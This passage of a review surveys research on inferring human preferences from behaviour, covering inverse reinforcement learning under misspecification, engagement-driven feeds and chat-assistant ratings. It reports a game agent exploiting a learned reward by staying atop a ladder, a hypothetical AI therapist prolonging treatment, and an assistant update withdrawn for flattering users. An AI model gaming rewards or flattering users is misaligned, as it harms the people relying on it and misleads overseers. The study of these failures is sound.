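The answer also depends on which part of the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exact conditions for a learner with unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that assumes noisy rationality is guaranteed to identify the best behaviour if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever pattern their mistakes otherwise follow.

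The donut buyer doesn't meet this condition, but someone with a milder version of the same bias would. If they gave the later step 0.8 of its weight, the donut would look worth 2.8 at the door and the meal 4.2, and they would choose the meal about 80% of the time. The learner would correctly rank the meal first, although it would estimate the difference in value as 1.4 instead of 3. It would rank the donut first if the weight fell below 5/8.

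A machine often needs to rank the alternatives as well as find the best option, in case the cafe is closed or a good meal conflicts with something else the person values. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming noisy rationality guarantees a correct ranking only if the learner is right about everything except possibly the person's reliability, β. The older assumption that people always act optimally guarantees it only if the learner makes no errors at all.

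The guarantees also fail if the learner is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes or about the person's discount rate, meaning how much less they value a reward for each step of delay. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 they are more or less unrelated. If the learner's discount rate is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This contradicts what Skalse and Abate supposed in 2022, that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct ranking.

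Suppose someone can go to a destination directly or through a halfway point, and values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its full size. Now add 900 to their reward for reaching the halfway point and subtract 1,000 from their reward for the next leg. From the start, the change is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so they behave exactly as before. But a learner that uses 0.91 instead of 0.9 would calculate 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If the other rewards at stake are only a few units, this reverses which route it ranks higher. The person's behaviour fits the reward function with or without the change, so the learner can't use that behaviour to work out which is right.

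Mistakes about how the world works cause a similar problem. Imagine a slippery floor where a step to the right lands straight to the right a third of the time and otherwise on one of the two diagonals to the right. One person values all three landings at 1. Another values the straight landing at −1 and each diagonal at 2. Stepping right is worth an average of 1 to both, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, only the first person would want to step right.

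These are worst cases. Few people have a reward of 900 for one stage of a journey and a penalty of 1,000 for the next, so that the two nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results might not hold if the learner considered only plausible reward functions, including the true one. The learner in the donut example got the order right with a rough guess at the weight because it already knew what each option was worth at the time. An approximate model of people's mistakes can therefore be enough, but only if the learner also knows something about what they could reasonably want.

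### Learning from people who all fall short

A learner can also avoid assuming a particular model of error. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give it only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The learner keeps every reward function under which the person stays within that limit. With several people, it keeps only the reward functions under which all of them stay within their limits. Kim and colleagues call these the feasible reward set.

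In the donut example, the person's choices left them worse off by about 2.74 an evening on average than if they had always gone to the cafe. Suppose the learner is given this figure as an upper limit on the person's average loss. The choices would then be consistent with anything from the cafe being better by 3 to the donut being better by about 31. This range includes the true value but doesn't settle which option is better. The result is less informative than one based on noisy rationality, but it isn't confidently wrong.

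Adding people can narrow the range if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 portals, where each simulated person knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the reward function the learner chose (zero is ideal). The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. A method based on noisy rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever people did often.

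They also trained a small language model to judge arithmetic exercises, using examples from five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average when trained with the new method, but only 32% of the time with the method based on noisy rationality. That is worse than the 50% for a model that gives every answer the same score.

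The approach needs someone to supply the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting with loose ones and tightening them while performance holds up. But a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function. The improvement from adding people depends on their having different weaknesses. If a thousand people all buy the donut 91 times in 100, the learner gets the same constraint from each of them. The 20 simulated people also had the same goal, so the learner could treat every difference between them as a difference in skill. That assumption would fail for people with different values.

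### When means look like ends

A learner can misread someone who has made no mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes from her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that wrongly concludes she enjoys vegetables has mistaken a means to health for an end in itself.

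Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible outcome, although the assistant is still encouraging something useful. Their example has a waiting state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1 and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent has to start again from the waiting state. Suppose that the wait averages 30 days, the other two stages take a day each and the goal is worth 20. Each cycle then earns 19 over an average of 32 days, or about 0.6 a day.

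Now suppose the learner gives the intermediate step a reward of 1, because people value getting there. Under this learned reward, the cycle yields 21 every 32 days, or about 0.66 a day, while staying at the intermediate step forever yields 1 a day. So the agent stays there, and the person in reality gets −1 a day.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever an agent can seldom return to the goal but can easily stay at a step on the way. Researchers had earlier trained a program to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who usually practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist was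 rewarded for each short success, and received nothing more once a patient had recovered, it could keep the patient repeating short exercises indefinitely.

The confusion can come from the standard way of learning from comparisons. The usual formula adds up the rewards within each clip, but people also judge a clip by where it seems to be heading. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. If neither of two clips reaches the treasure, the formula predicts that people will have no preference, but they would prefer the one in which the robot gets closer. The learner can fit this preference only by assigning a reward to being close.

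Van Roy describes an alternative that he and Marklund proposed, which adds a separate term for how promising the end of each clip looks and learns both parts from the comparisons. This models how people judge, but not their errors. It would also need to account for errors if people were wrong about the consequences of their choices, for example if Alice's vegetables came in a sauce that was worse for her than ice cream.

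The proof covers only the three-state example, and the therapist is hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues say their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict to hold in real settings. But the program on the ladder suggests that something similar happens, at least in games.

### Where noisy rationality is good enough

Noisy rationality has lasted for good reasons. It has one adjustable number and gives every action some probability, so a few slips don't make a person's behaviour impossible to explain. Researchers can fit it to very large problems, such as route choices in Google Maps. Hong and colleagues, who are trying to improve on it, say it has had great success in many applications.

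Replacing the random-noise model also has drawbacks. A model that includes more biases has more numbers that could be wrong. The sensitivity to discount rates that Skalse and Abate found affects almost any model in which people discount each further step of delay by the same proportion, not just noisy rationality. A researcher who adds short-sightedness to the model has to estimate how short-sighted people are, and published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

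The defence holds best for tasks in which people usually get things right, such as choosing a familiar driving route or, in Steinhardt and Evans's example, choosing a favourite photo from a display where everything relevant is in view. In such tasks the best action is probably also the most common one, which is the condition that Skalse and Abate identified. The defence is also stronger if the machine only has to find the best option in the setting where it watched people choose. Skalse and Abate prove that even a learner with a perfectly correct model of this kind has no guarantee of finding the best behaviour once the same actions lead to different outcomes.

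The defence is much weaker for food, tobacco, borrowing and unfinished papers, where the good and bad effects of a choice come at different times. It is also weaker for a machine meant to help people in new ways, because that changes the setting.

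## What clicks and ratings show about what people want

Social media feeds and chat assistants learn from the behaviour of real people, so researchers can use them to test whether treating behaviour as preference does harm outside a simulation. The results are harder to score than in a simulation because researchers can't look up what a real user values. They mostly compare what people do with what they say they want, and sometimes with how they feel afterwards.

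### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of those, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. The manufacturer has no interest in selling snacks, because it profits only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another one or recommend it to friends.

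The designers wanted the pantry to learn preferences, but it learned to predict eating. Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem, because the designers have to infer a mental state from data that record only behaviour. Sonar requires a similar inference. It records how long a sound takes to return to the submarine, and converts the delay into a distance using the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Collecting more echoes wouldn't help a crew that didn't know the physics. The problem of misspecification arises in products in the same way, since more clicks won't reveal what users want unless the designers know how wanting something leads to clicking on it.

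The comparison with sonar slightly overstates how well psychology can infer preferences from behaviour. Psychologists disagree about how preferences lead to behaviour, whereas physicists agree on how sound travels through seawater. Psychologists also have no equivalent of the known object that a crew can often use to check a reading.

Mistakes can cause the same problem as temptation. Developers of software that reads X-rays usually train it on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have a record of what was physically wrong with each patient. They want the software to learn the radiologists' expertise, but the diagnoses also contain mistakes, which software that matched them perfectly would repeat. Errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. After several clear X-rays in a row, a radiologist may also start to feel that a positive one is due.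 Kleinberg et al. know of no system for automating medical judgements that allows for fatigue, and developers typically don't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

### A user with an impulsive and a reflective part

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. This sets aside the common explanation that feeds are unsatisfying because platforms earn money from attention whether or not users enjoy themselves.

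The user looks at one item after another. An impulsive part of the user reacts to each item at once. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next before the reflective part has a say. If it doesn't, the reflective part decides whether to stay. The reflective part also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows that the impulsive part may keep it there too long. Four numbers describe the situation:

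- v is the average value of an item to the reflective part while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective part wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive part, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness.

A visit has two stages. In the first, the reflective part is interested and gains v − W from each item. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each one, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second stage it wants to leave. It gets nothing from the content and loses W on every item, but it can't go until an item fails to hook the impulsive part. That may happen with the last item of the first stage, in which case the second stage has no length at all. Its average length is p/(1 − p). Adding the stages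 together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average gain to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness increases the first expression and decreases the second. Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and the platform tries two ways of improving its content.

| Content | q | p | Average session | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
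| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14. One removes most of the benefit the user gets from visiting and the other increases it, but a platform can't distinguish them by session length alone.

If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, the average session reaches 15 items when p is 5/6, and the user's gain falls to zero. Beyond that point the reflective part does better by staying away, so the average session drops to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is all the platform can change, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if the app didn't exist. Judged by engagement, such a user would look more and more satisfied until they deleted their account.

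Moreish content can be good for users, because content that hooks people is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises with moreishness, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. The user's gain then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5, and falls after that. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where the average session is almost 19 items and the gain has fallen to zero. A platform that banned everything moreish would leave this user with 5 instead of 6. Kleinberg and colleagues compare moreish content to potato chips and other content to salad. A host who automatically refills the bowl does harm if it holds chips but not if it holds salad, and they would expect the effect of a feature such as autoplay to depend on the content in the same way.

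The model counts only the reflective part's gains as welfare, so the impulsive part's enjoyment of those extra items does not count. Bernheim and Rangel would not make that assumption about the person who plans a salad and then orders a burger. The model also assumes that the reflective part correctly predicts how its visits will go. Someone who always expects to stop after ten items could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off, which would be a worse outcome than any in the model.

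Asking people what they would accept to skip a visit could distinguish two cases that look the same within a session. The user in the second row of the table would skip a visit for anything worth more than 1, while the user in the third row would want at least 7.

### Feeds that follow clicks

An audit of Facebook found that what the platform showed people, based on their past choices, differed from what they said they wanted. *The Inversion Problem* describes the audit, in which Agan and colleagues compared Feed, which ranks posts by a user's friends, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. For white users in the United States, Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse was true for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for how interested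 each user was in the content. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from both groups about equally.

The researchers also had evidence suggesting that the bias came from a lack of reflection. People scroll through a feed quickly and almost automatically but choose friends with more thought, and People You May Know did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version of a recommender, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased. Both findings support the reflective answer without relying on what people say they prefer.

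Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran a preregistered audit of Twitter. They compared the tweets chosen by its engagement-based ranking with those users would have seen if the newest came first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose, even though it drew on records of their behaviour and the alternative sorted tweets only by time.

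Milli and colleagues also explored what would happen if the feed followed users' stated preferences. That feed contained less anger, partisan content and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

A few experiments test welfare more directly by having people stop using social media for a while. *The Inversion Problem* reports that these people end up happier. Kleinberg and colleagues, citing the same two studies, say more cautiously that people do not appear less happy and some appear happier. Either result counts against using hours of use as a measure of benefit. But the experiments remove everything at once, including advertising, arguments and friends' holiday photographs, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from ranking content as if clicks were preferences.

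### Twenty young adults and their news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured both kinds of preference in the same people. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and was told to react instinctively. Four of the posts came from good sources, such as fact-checkers and science magazines, and four from poor ones, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan sites. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

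Participants gave significantly more coins to the good sources but had not reacted to them significantly more often. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy post once and then getting a lot of similar content.

Twenty of them went on to an interview, where each chose one of three fictional users, such as a 24-year-old activist or a young conservative, and designed a feed for that person by picking and ordering posts from a set of 15. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most participants also found their own feeds more satisfying.

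The study provides little evidence about how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues defined it as reacting to poor-quality content but then giving that kind of content no more than one coin. They left out the four people who showed no gap because they wanted to learn how the others explained theirs. The two tasks were also likely to produce different answers even if neither answer was a mistake, because people were told to act on instinct against a clock in one and to imagine an ideal in the other. Similarly, people give different prices for a mug depending on whether they already own it.

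Four of the twenty people built feeds that looked much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking as a company would. The other two said they wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which outlets were reliable and chose attention-grabbing posts instead. A system that learned from these two people's feeds would have got their values wrong, even though they had plenty of time to think.

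### The reminder to go to sleep

A platform can know that its users watch too much and still fail to reduce their viewing if its recommender keeps learning from what they watch. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign by a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short clips kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform's ranking system gave these clips a small boost between one and five in the morning, until the user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who got the ordinary feed.

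During the campaign week, the first group used the app 14.75% more than the second group between one and five in the morning, and 2.18% more overall. Only about 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received one because of the boost. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the first group.

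Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and had shown them too few to find out. When the reminders appeared, people watched them, and the system adjusted the rest of the feed in response. Its recommendations shifted towards videos about games, astrology and anime, and away from books, cars and current affairs. Categories that had gone together with celebrity content before the campaign gained the most. If people had watched the clips only because they were new, the effect would probably have faded once the clips stopped, and would not have spread to other kinds of video in this way.

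Luo and colleagues describe the change as a correction that brought the system closer to users' "true preferences". Their evidence is that people watched more, and watched a larger share of what the system offered. In the model of the two-part user, a platform would see the same result whether its content had become more valuable or more moreish. The experiment does establish that a recommender which treats viewing as approval can turn a request to stop watching into a reason to show people more. It doesn't establish that users were worse off, because Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or ask users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed up.

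### What users of chat assistants reward

Ratings seem a better guide than clicks because people have to form an opinion before rating something, though they usually give the rating straight away. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that the update had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

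*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies with similar findings. In one large analysis of conversations, exchanges in which the assistant made decisions for users could get higher approval ratings, for example when it wrote out a sensitive personal message word for word. Another study found that people preferred AI advice even when experts judged it to be worse. In a third, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering assistant became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

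Some of these findings count more strongly against ratings than others. Someone who can't find the words for a condolence letter may be right to approve of an assistant that writes it. The quarrel is a clearer case against ratings, because the advice feels good when the person reads it but later damages the friendship. This also harms the friend, who never rated the advice.

Cheng and colleagues studied how often people treat an assistant as an oracle, which they define as asking it for a verdict on a personal matter, such as whether the user's manager was unfair or what the user should do this evening. Asking for the considerations on each side, or for a list of options, does not count. The researchers built a tool that sorts a person's messages this way and shows them the results. Fifty-two Americans used it on their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December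 2022 and August 2026. Among the personal questions, the odds that a given person would ask for a verdict rose by about 40% a year.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named beforehand the role in which they used AI most often. They tended to overestimate how often they used it for things like weighing up perspectives. When people listed a role like this among their top three, it was among their three least common uses 40% of the time, compared with 12% for the oracle roles. After seeing the report, two thirds expressed surprise. One wrote of feeling "a little gross" about having asked what to do more often than for help in working things out.

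When the researchers asked the 52 participants for one change they would make, 19 said they would use AI less as an oracle. Twenty-three said they used AI overall more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. When asked how an assistant should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. Yet in their records, the AI's most common role was deciding for the user. An assistant that inferred how people want to be treated from those requests would make more decisions for them than most of these participants say they want.

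This evidence is limited. Of the 932 people who began the initial survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study, all of whom already used assistants regularly for personal matters. The report labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather be the second kind of person. Cheng and colleagues avoided suggesting any harms, but participants may have inferred some from the labels. The researchers also did not follow participants to see whether anyone changed their habits.

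What people ask for also depends on who they think is listening. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with an AI system, and told some of them that it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI asked for verdicts in 20% of their messages, compared with 11% for the others. Part of the difference may come from the system's behavior, since it was instructed to act like a human in one condition. The assistant's manner also matters. In a three-week trial with 1,015 people, those with a flattering assistant asked for verdicts in 5.4% of messages and those with a balanced one in 4.4%. But the figure was 5.5% with an assistant that contradicted people, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Developers who train on users' requests are therefore learning partly from habits that their own earlier choices encouraged.

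### What the Google Maps score measures

Route choice is the best case for learning values from behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) measures route quality by how often a model's preferred route is identical to the one the traveller took. A simpler method, which picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8% of driving routes worldwide. The paper's model matched 49.6%, a relative increase of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, in the smaller area where data were available, the increase was about 24%.

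So the model chose a different route from the driver about half the time. Many of these routes will have differed by only a street or two, since a single different turn prevents a match. On a more lenient measure, how much the two routes overlap, the model scored 72% and the simpler method 69%.

A better match means that the model predicts travellers better, but, as with the donut buyer, this doesn't show that it has captured what they value. Two features of the data make that harder to judge. The trips came from people using Google Maps' navigation mode, so some of the match may reflect drivers following directions the app had already given them. The test trips also came from the same two-week period and the same roads as the training trips, so the test didn't include the kind of new situation that tends to reveal wrong values.

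One of the model's successes shows how far a learned reward can be from a value. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The standard method sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Because people drove through the gate, the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road, which produced the right route. The reward compensates for the map's error and doesn't measure what drivers care about. Barnes and colleagues say that, despite their efforts to filter out poor routes, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer.

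Modelling how people plan also improved accuracy slightly. The most accurate version assumed that drivers compare all possible routes for about the next ten steps and use a rough estimate beyond that. It matched more trips than versions that assumed a driver considers every path to the destination, or only the single best one after each turn. But the gain over the next-best method was 0.4% for driving, which suggests that a learner loses little in this domain by getting human planning slightly wrong.

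The model is probably still good for drivers. Most of them just want to arrive, and they find out the same day how long the journey took. These facts make it useful to match drivers' behaviour, but the score doesn't capture them. Applied to late-night video, the same score would have counted the sleep reminders as a success.

### When people say what they would like to want

Answering a question about preferences is a form of behaviour. The answer depends on what the person wants, but also on what they remember, what they think they ought to want and who is asking. So when stated and revealed preferences disagree, the stated ones aren't automatically more reliable.

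The Facebook audit is a good example, because the socially acceptable answer to its survey is obvious. People who prefer posts by friends of their own race might well tell a researcher that they have no preference. If the survey had been the only evidence, it would have been hard to know whether Feed had its users' preferences wrong or the users had misreported them. The friend suggestions help because they are based on choices people made slowly and for themselves. Even these choices aren't decisive, since people who choose slowly also have time to think about how a choice will look.

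Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They never labelled any posts as divisive or low in quality, and in the interviews they asked people to design a feed for somebody else, so that nobody had to defend their own habits. But people may want others to read balanced, factual news without much wanting to read it themselves. This may also explain why the study's findings differ from those of the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues. The feeds that Kim and colleagues' participants designed contained about as varied a mixture of political views as the engagement ranking, and the researchers concluded that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. Milli and colleagues, who asked users about tweets for their own feeds, found that it might. The mixture in the designed feeds may also reflect who took part and what they were shown, since thirty per cent of the young adults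 were political independents and the 15 posts they had to choose from were already mixed.

Some answers are sincere but wrong. Most of Cheng and colleagues' participants misidentified the roles they used most, though they had nothing to gain by misreporting them. Other answers change from day to day. One of the young adults said people might feel liberal on some days and something else on others, and another thought many users have no strong preference. If people form some preferences only when asked, a survey about an ideal feed can record an opinion they didn't hold before the question.

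A person's answer can also reflect their ideals rather than their goals. Someone who gives most of their coins to fact-checking may sincerely believe that a good citizen would read it, but have no plans to do so. A feed built on that answer would bore them, and they might leave for another app. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "true" preferences may be impossible to establish, and argue only that answers people have had time to consider come closer than their clicks do. That seems plausible for news, but is less clear for the 19 people who said they would use AI less as an oracle. One participant said of their record that they get overwhelmed by decisions and want something else to handle them. This may be a weakness, or a reasonable use of the assistant that looked worse on a chart than it was.

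## Models that infer goals from flawed behaviour

Someone who keeps asking an assistant what to do may be giving in to a weakness or sensibly saving effort. The requests look alike, but the two explanations predict different things about what else the person will do, and a learner with a model of each can use the difference. Researchers build such learners in two steps. They write a program that turns goals, beliefs and weaknesses into the kinds of choices a person would make. Then they run it in reverse, looking for the goals, beliefs and weaknesses that best account for the choices they observed. This approach, Bayesian inverse planning, relies on Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

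P(explanation | choices) ∝ P(choices | explanation) × P(explanation)

The program gives the probability of the choices under each explanation. The last term is how plausible the explanation was before anyone saw the choices.

Suppose a learner observes a person on three evenings. On two evenings the person stops at a donut shop, and on the third they take a long detour around it to eat at a vegetarian cafe. The learner initially assigns equal probability to two explanations: the person prefers donuts, or they prefer the cafe but find donuts hard to resist at close range. Suppose a donut lover stops at the shop with probability 0.9 and takes the detour with probability 0.02, while a tempted cafe lover does so with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1. The probability of the three evenings is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0162 under the first explanation and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 under the second. The learner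 then gives the second explanation a probability of 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.0162), or 69%, even though the person chose donuts twice and the cafe only once.

The detour has this effect because someone who simply liked donuts would have little reason to take it. But the result depends on how erratic people are in the learner's model. If donut lovers in that model took the detour 10% of the time, the probability that this person prefers the cafe would be only 31%.

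### Temptation, foresight and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a learner of this kind for a small grid of streets with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. They began with a noisily rational planner and gave it hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30th day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

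The donut buyer from the earlier example, who gave the next step a third of its weight, fits this formula with k = 2. For them, the donut was worth 6 at the time and −4 a step later, while the cafe meal was worth 1 and then 4. If the two places are equally far away, the value the person places on each option changes as they approach.

| Steps away | Donut | Cafe meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6/7 − 4/9 = 0.41 | 1/7 + 4/9 = 0.59 |
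| 2 | 6/5 − 4/7 = 0.63 | 1/5 + 4/7 = 0.77 |
| 1 | 6/3 − 4/5 = 1.20 | 1/3 + 4/5 = 1.13 |
| 0 | 6 − 4/3 = 4.67 | 1 + 4/3 = 2.33 |

The person sets out wanting the meal but switches to the donut when it is one step away. Someone who discounted each additional step by the same proportion would never switch, because the relative weights of the two moments would be the same at any distance.

People respond to such a reversal differently depending on whether they expect it. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do now. They take the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut shop, and end up going into the donut shop. A sophisticated planner predicts the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. If there is no other route, they may go straight to the nearest donut shop, since they expect to end up with a donut anyway. In the program, the two planners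 differ only in how they evaluate a later choice. The naive planner still measures delays from the present, while the sophisticated planner measures them from the time of that choice.

Evans and colleagues also let the planner be wrong about the world. It assigns probabilities to facts such as whether the noodle shop is open, and revises them as it sees more. The learner then has to jointly infer what each restaurant is worth to the person, what they believe, whether they are naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all, how strongly they discount, and how noisy their choices are. It produces a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each combination.

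The combinations matter because one inference limits another. If a naive planner heads for the cafe and ends up with a donut, they must value the cafe more than the donut, or they would not have set out for it. But they can't value it much more, or they would have walked past the donut shop. If the noodle shop is closed, the sophisticated planner's detour may also be explained by a false belief: the person wanted noodles, thought the shop was open and settled for the cafe when they found it closed.

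Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three episodes in which the person chose the donut shop twice and took the detour to the cafe once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. This figure rose when they set the learner to treat very noisy behaviour as less likely. A learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to explain the detour as noise. Three episodes justify only a modest conclusion such as 0.59, and a machine that reached it would have good reason to ask the person before restricting their access to donuts.

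### Comparing the learner with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences by comparing their learner with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the person usually preferred the cafe and knew where everything was. They then rated explanations for either the visit to the donut shop or the detour. The highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation for the visit and avoiding temptation for the detour.

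Without that background, people thought of temptation less often. When another 71 people wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs and simple differences in taste more often than temptation. The learner also ranked both explanations above time inconsistency, because temptation explains the routes only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range.

The final experiment repeated the three episodes with 50 judges. Evans and colleagues report that 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the learner's 0.59. But their margin of error is 7 points either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. The usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin about twice as wide. The experiment is better evidence against the simpler theory that people take whatever someone chooses most often to be what they prefer, because far fewer than half would then have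 picked the cafe.

Agreement with human judges shows that a learner reasons about behaviour somewhat as people do. Unless people are good at inferring goals from the behaviour in question, it is not evidence that the learner is right. Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at this in simple, familiar situations, and they list finding another standard for testing learners among the priorities for later work.

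### Goals behind failed plans

People also fail because their plans were bad from the start. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that powerful AI systems may eventually need to understand such failures to act in people's collective interest. A system would have to recognise that people often fail to achieve their goals, without concluding that they never had those goals. The authors list gaps between goals and intentions, intentions and actions, beliefs and conclusions, and ideals and practices. Their learner deals with one source of these gaps, people's limited ability to think ahead.

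They tested it in a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, where each key works once. Someone who wants the blue gem might use their only key on the first of two doors because it brings them closer, then get stuck at the second. A learner that assumes the person planned the whole route would struggle to explain this, since using the key there put the blue gem out of reach.

The planner in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program searches for a route only until it uses up a randomly chosen budget. It tends to explore positions that look promising, judging them by the distance travelled plus a rough estimate of the distance left. It then follows the partial route it found, and plans again when the route runs out or something unexpected happens. Medium budgets are the most likely, because very short plans are of little use and very long ones take too much effort.

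To work backwards from moves to goals, the learner keeps many guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and drops poor ones. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it never solves the whole maze for every possible goal. In the gem maze, it took less than a second per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for a standard IRL method.

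Three quarters of the way through a path, the learner ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. The standard method managed 33%, no better than guessing among three gems, because it had not finished its calculations within the limit the researchers set. When they gave it the paths in advance so that it could concentrate on the relevant parts of the maze, it reached 80%. The new learner was therefore more accurate largely because it was faster. But in a pilot study with eight people, its inferences about the paths also matched human ones much more closely, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method given the paths in advance.

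Most of the paths came from the same program that the learner was inverting, which favoured the learner. On paths made by five real people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. It did worse on paths from a program that judged progress more crudely. Its accuracy in the word puzzle fell from 87% to 43%, partly because the behaviour was also more random.

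### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of mistake to this planner. The simulated agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer". It can also do something it did not intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

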